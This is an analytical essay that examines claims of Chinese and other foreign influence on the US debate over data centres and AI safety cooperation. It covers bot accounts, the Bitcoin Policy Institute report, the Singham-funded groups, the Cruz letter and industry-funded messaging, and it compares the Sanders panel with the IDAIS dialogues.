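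X made a similar announcement in late August. It had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people saw the posts, or what the other accounts were doing. X's owner, Elon Musk, also depends on data centres for his AI business.

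Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." She reports that Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. That would be typical. She had studied six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US elections, and 84% of their roughly 706,000 posts did not get a single like. The observatory closed after political attacks on this kind of research, so she has her own reasons to want it back, but those would hardly lead her to play down foreign campaigns.

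American opposition to data centres is far larger than these accounts could explain. Axios cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in early August, an increase of about 32 million adults. To cause the whole rise, each of the 200 accounts would have had to persuade around 160,000 people, but most such accounts rarely get even one like.

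OpenAI and X showed that people in China secretly tried to inflame an American argument. It is reasonable to infer that some part of the Chinese state wanted this, though OpenAI could trace the first group only as far as a contractor and its probable clients. Neither company described posts that called for a treaty, a joint slowdown or cooperation on catastrophic risk. Slowing American data centres would help China without requiring anything of it, so it isn't surprising that the posts were about electricity bills.

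### The Bitcoin Policy Institute report

Lyman tried to connect the data centre debate to the Sanders panel. He told WIRED that the panel first led him to look into the subject. His report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), came out on 18 May and described the panel as "the culmination of an influence campaign". Four days earlier, Bessent had announced his own talks with Beijing. Lyman had been Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury, and before that he worked for Riot Platforms, a company in the data centre business.

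He described three sources of foreign influence. The first was Chinese and Russian state media. The Chinese outlets CGTN, China Daily and Global Times ran stories on how American data centres raise electricity bills, while Beijing was subsidising up to half of its own data centres' energy costs. This is good evidence of a double standard, but the outlets published openly under their own names.

The second was a group of non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The third was foreign charities, mostly European. Lyman cites a finding that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. A foundation set up by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave $1,255,000 to a charity whose sister organisation was one of more than 230 that signed a public letter demanding a moratorium.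 Sanders introduced his bill 107 days after the letter.

Lyman took this timing as a sign of coordination, but three and a half months is long enough for a senator's staff to read a public letter and turn its demands into a bill. Wyss's money is foreign, but the report doesn't show that it is Chinese. Lyman conceded that he had not established whether the three sources work together, and instead described their "convergence on a single policy outcome".

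His evidence about the panel is weaker still. He showed that Xue and Zeng hold state posts and have often appeared in Chinese state media. In 2022, for example, Zeng used one of Xi's slogans in an article for China Daily. Lyman also wrote that Xue had criticised US chip controls on CGTN in February 2025 and took the same position on the Senate panel "two months later". The panel was 14 months later, and Xue did not mention chip controls there. Lyman offered no evidence that Beijing arranged the invitations, paid for the event or told any of the speakers what to say.

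Lyman is more careful about the public. He wrote that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the power grid. In September he repeated this to a House subcommittee, saying "two things can be true at once", that there is a foreign campaign and that Americans have real concerns, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*. In his report, the best-known one alleging foreign influence, he also accepted that the United States and China might one day have to negotiate over AI safety, so the report doesn't reject coordination in principle.

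### The Singham groups

The groups that Singham funds raise harder questions than the European charities do. In 2023 the New York Times described them as part of a global web of Chinese propaganda. Singham gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News count that Lyman cites. The non-profits share staff and offices, and often publish one another's articles. One, the research institute Tricontinental, has criticised US chip restrictions since 2021 and opened a 2023 newsletter by quoting a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson about them. CodePink, an anti-war group whose co-founder Jodie Evans is married to Singham, got about a quarter of its budget from his network. It has campaigned against specific data centres in Louisiana and Wyoming.

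Singham told the New York Times that he does not work for or take orders from any government. The People's Forum, a New York group he funds, described him in 2021 as "a Marxist comrade" who sold his company and gave most of the money to political education and similar causes. His denial could be true, since a rich man who admires the Chinese government might pay for work it likes without instruction from Beijing.

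Several parts of Congress have looked into the network:

- The House Ways and Means Committee wrote about the People's Forum in September 2025, questioned Tricontinental in February 2026 and held a hearing the next day. In April its chairman joined the head of the House committee on China in asking the tax authorities to examine the groups.
- Senator Chuck Grassley's Judiciary Committee asked the Justice Department to decide whether the American groups should register under FARA.
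- House Republicans later subpoenaed the People's Forum.
- Senator Tom Cotton called for a Justice Department investigation of foreign efforts to undermine AI infrastructure, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*.
- The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers in June for a briefing on foreign propaganda against data centres.

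These letters and subpoenas are requests for information, not findings. When Lyman published his report in May, the Justice Department had not charged any of the groups under FARA, and none had lost its tax exemption. He thought this was a political choice rather than a lack of evidence. *The Campaign to Kill American AI Runs Through San Francisco*, published by Garry's List, an advocacy site hostile to the groups, says a federal grand jury is investigating the network for fraud and possible money laundering. Even if that is correct, these are financial crimes, and a charge would not necessarily show that Beijing directed anyone.

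Lyman also overstates one piece of evidence. He writes that Singham's payments in India were "judicially identified" as Chinese government money, but his source is a police charge sheet, not a court ruling.

A FARA case might not need to involve the Chinese state. Because Singham lives in Shanghai, he could count as a foreign principal, and the groups might have to register if they acted at his request. Failing to do so would be a serious breach of disclosure law, but it would not establish whether he was acting for the Chinese state.

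Lyman told the House panel in September that the network had taken part in 21 campaigns in 14 states. He said these campaigns contributed to 10 moratoriums and to delays or cuts affecting $23.6 billion of planned investment. His own report had counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May. Even if those 54 included all 10, the network had no recorded part in the other 44. Where it did take part, the local council might have voted the same way without it.

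The work Lyman cites is about data centres, chip controls and the American military's use of AI, and none of it resembles what the safety researchers want. Tricontinental argues that China is overcoming American restrictions, while researchers who want a joint slowdown are asking China to accept new restrictions.

### The Cruz letter and the industry's own messages

Some allegations of foreign influence on AI policy concern countries other than China. In a November 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz objected that the British non-profit GovAI was holding its San Francisco conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He also called GovAI's American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" and pointed out that most of its directors were foreign citizens. GovAI said it was aware of his request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted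 Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

Cruz may have had a point about registration, but he found much of his evidence in GovAI's own annual report and website, so the centre was hardly hiding its work. He gave no evidence that the British government told it what to say. His main complaint was that European rules would make the United States fall behind China. About a year and a half later, critics of the Sanders panel raised the same fear in arguing against people who wanted to talk to China.

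American companies and investors also pay to influence this debate. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* describes a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, a non-profit linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir. The non-profit paid social media influencers "to spread pro-AI messaging and stoke fears about China", and many viewers probably didn't know they were watching political messages from companies. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the head of the American Edge Project, another pro-technology group, claiming that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves".

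Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that wealthy investors who back data centres have also accused named opponents of having Chinese support, but could not directly link them to China.

FARA doesn't apply to an American company that pays an American influencer, and wanting to sell AI is very different from working for a rival government. But in both cases the audience has the same reason to want to know who is paying. Warnings about China can still be true when industry funds them, as can complaints about electricity bills when they appear in Chinese posts.

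### The six questions applied

The table applies the six earlier questions to the Sanders panel and to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the meetings that produced the scientists' joint statements.

| Question | Sanders panel | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Critics produced no evidence of Chinese money | A small non-profit runs the series, and a state-backed institute helped with the Beijing meeting |
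| Who decides? | Sanders invited the speakers and asked the questions | Scientists from both countries sign a joint text |
| What do they disclose? | The event was public, but Sanders left out Xue's cabinet post | Statements and signatories are public, but the discussions are private |
| Do they oppose Beijing's interests? | Hardly, apart from a halt to superintelligence | To some extent, through audits and delays to open models |
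| Do they ask the same of both states? | The speakers did, but Sanders's bill would stop only American construction | Yes |
| Did the view come before the contact? | Yes, for Tegmark and Krueger | Yes, for the Western founders |

The case for IDAIS is weakest on funding, because its joint statements list the signatories but not the donors. It is reasonable to ask who paid for each meeting, including travel and hospitality in China, and a complete list of funders would answer that.

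IDAIS's statements don't mention export controls, which is weak evidence in either direction. Some other people who favour talks, including Chan and Amodei, do support the controls. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called the Chinese Communist Party "our adversary" and wanted Washington to talk to it from a position of strength, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*.

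The order of events is the clearest evidence that the Western scientists reached their views independently. Tegmark says he has been warning about AI since at least 2014. He organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Krueger started the statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed that year. Both came before the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. If the idea had come from Beijing, Beijing would also have had to persuade the leading American AI companies of it.

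No court, government agency, congressional committee or company has publicly found that Beijing directed a researcher who urges cooperation on catastrophic AI risk. The covert accounts posted about data centres and tariffs, and the inquiries into Singham concern groups with a different agenda.

This doesn't prove that no such researcher exists. A well-run operation would be hard to detect, and investigators have mostly looked elsewhere. Anyone who makes the accusation should be able to point to a payment, an instruction or a hidden relationship, and so far nobody has.

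The accusations against Xue and Zeng need a separate answer because the Chinese state has power over people who live in China and sit on its committees. There is no public evidence that an official told them what to say to Sanders, but an official might not have needed to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the experts behind China's AI safety association, who include both men, appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk. Even if they are, they could still avoid saying anything that would embarrass the Chinese government.

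### An honest advocate can still help a rival

Critics have a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone being a Chinese agent. An American who sincerely fears AI might persuade Congress to slow American companies while Chinese companies carry on. Beijing would benefit just as much as if it had paid for the campaign. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, made roughly this point when he called Sanders's moratorium "idiocy" because it would help China in the AI race. Senator John Fetterman, another Democrat, called the moratorium "China First".

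This is a fair objection to a moratorium that applies only in the United States. Sanders also wants international cooperation, but his bill could become law without China promising to slow down. The objection is much weaker against proposals that would bind both countries, and it hardly applies to an incident channel, which gives neither side an advantage.

Helping a rival is also a common side effect of policies that people support for other reasons. Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China helps Chinese AI companies, yet the Trump administration allowed it under certain conditions. At the September hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Congress to examine the administration's handling of chip exports alongside foreign influence. Supporters of the sales could answer that the United States gains more than it loses, and supporters of cooperation can say the same about avoiding a catastrophe.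 Either claim might be wrong, and checking it requires comparing what each country would gain and lose.

An advocate's motives matter more when people have to rely on the advocate's word, for example about what Chinese officials said in a private meeting. They matter much less for a published proposal, because critics can check what it would require of China. A moratorium that ended if Chinese companies kept building would be much harder to call "China First".
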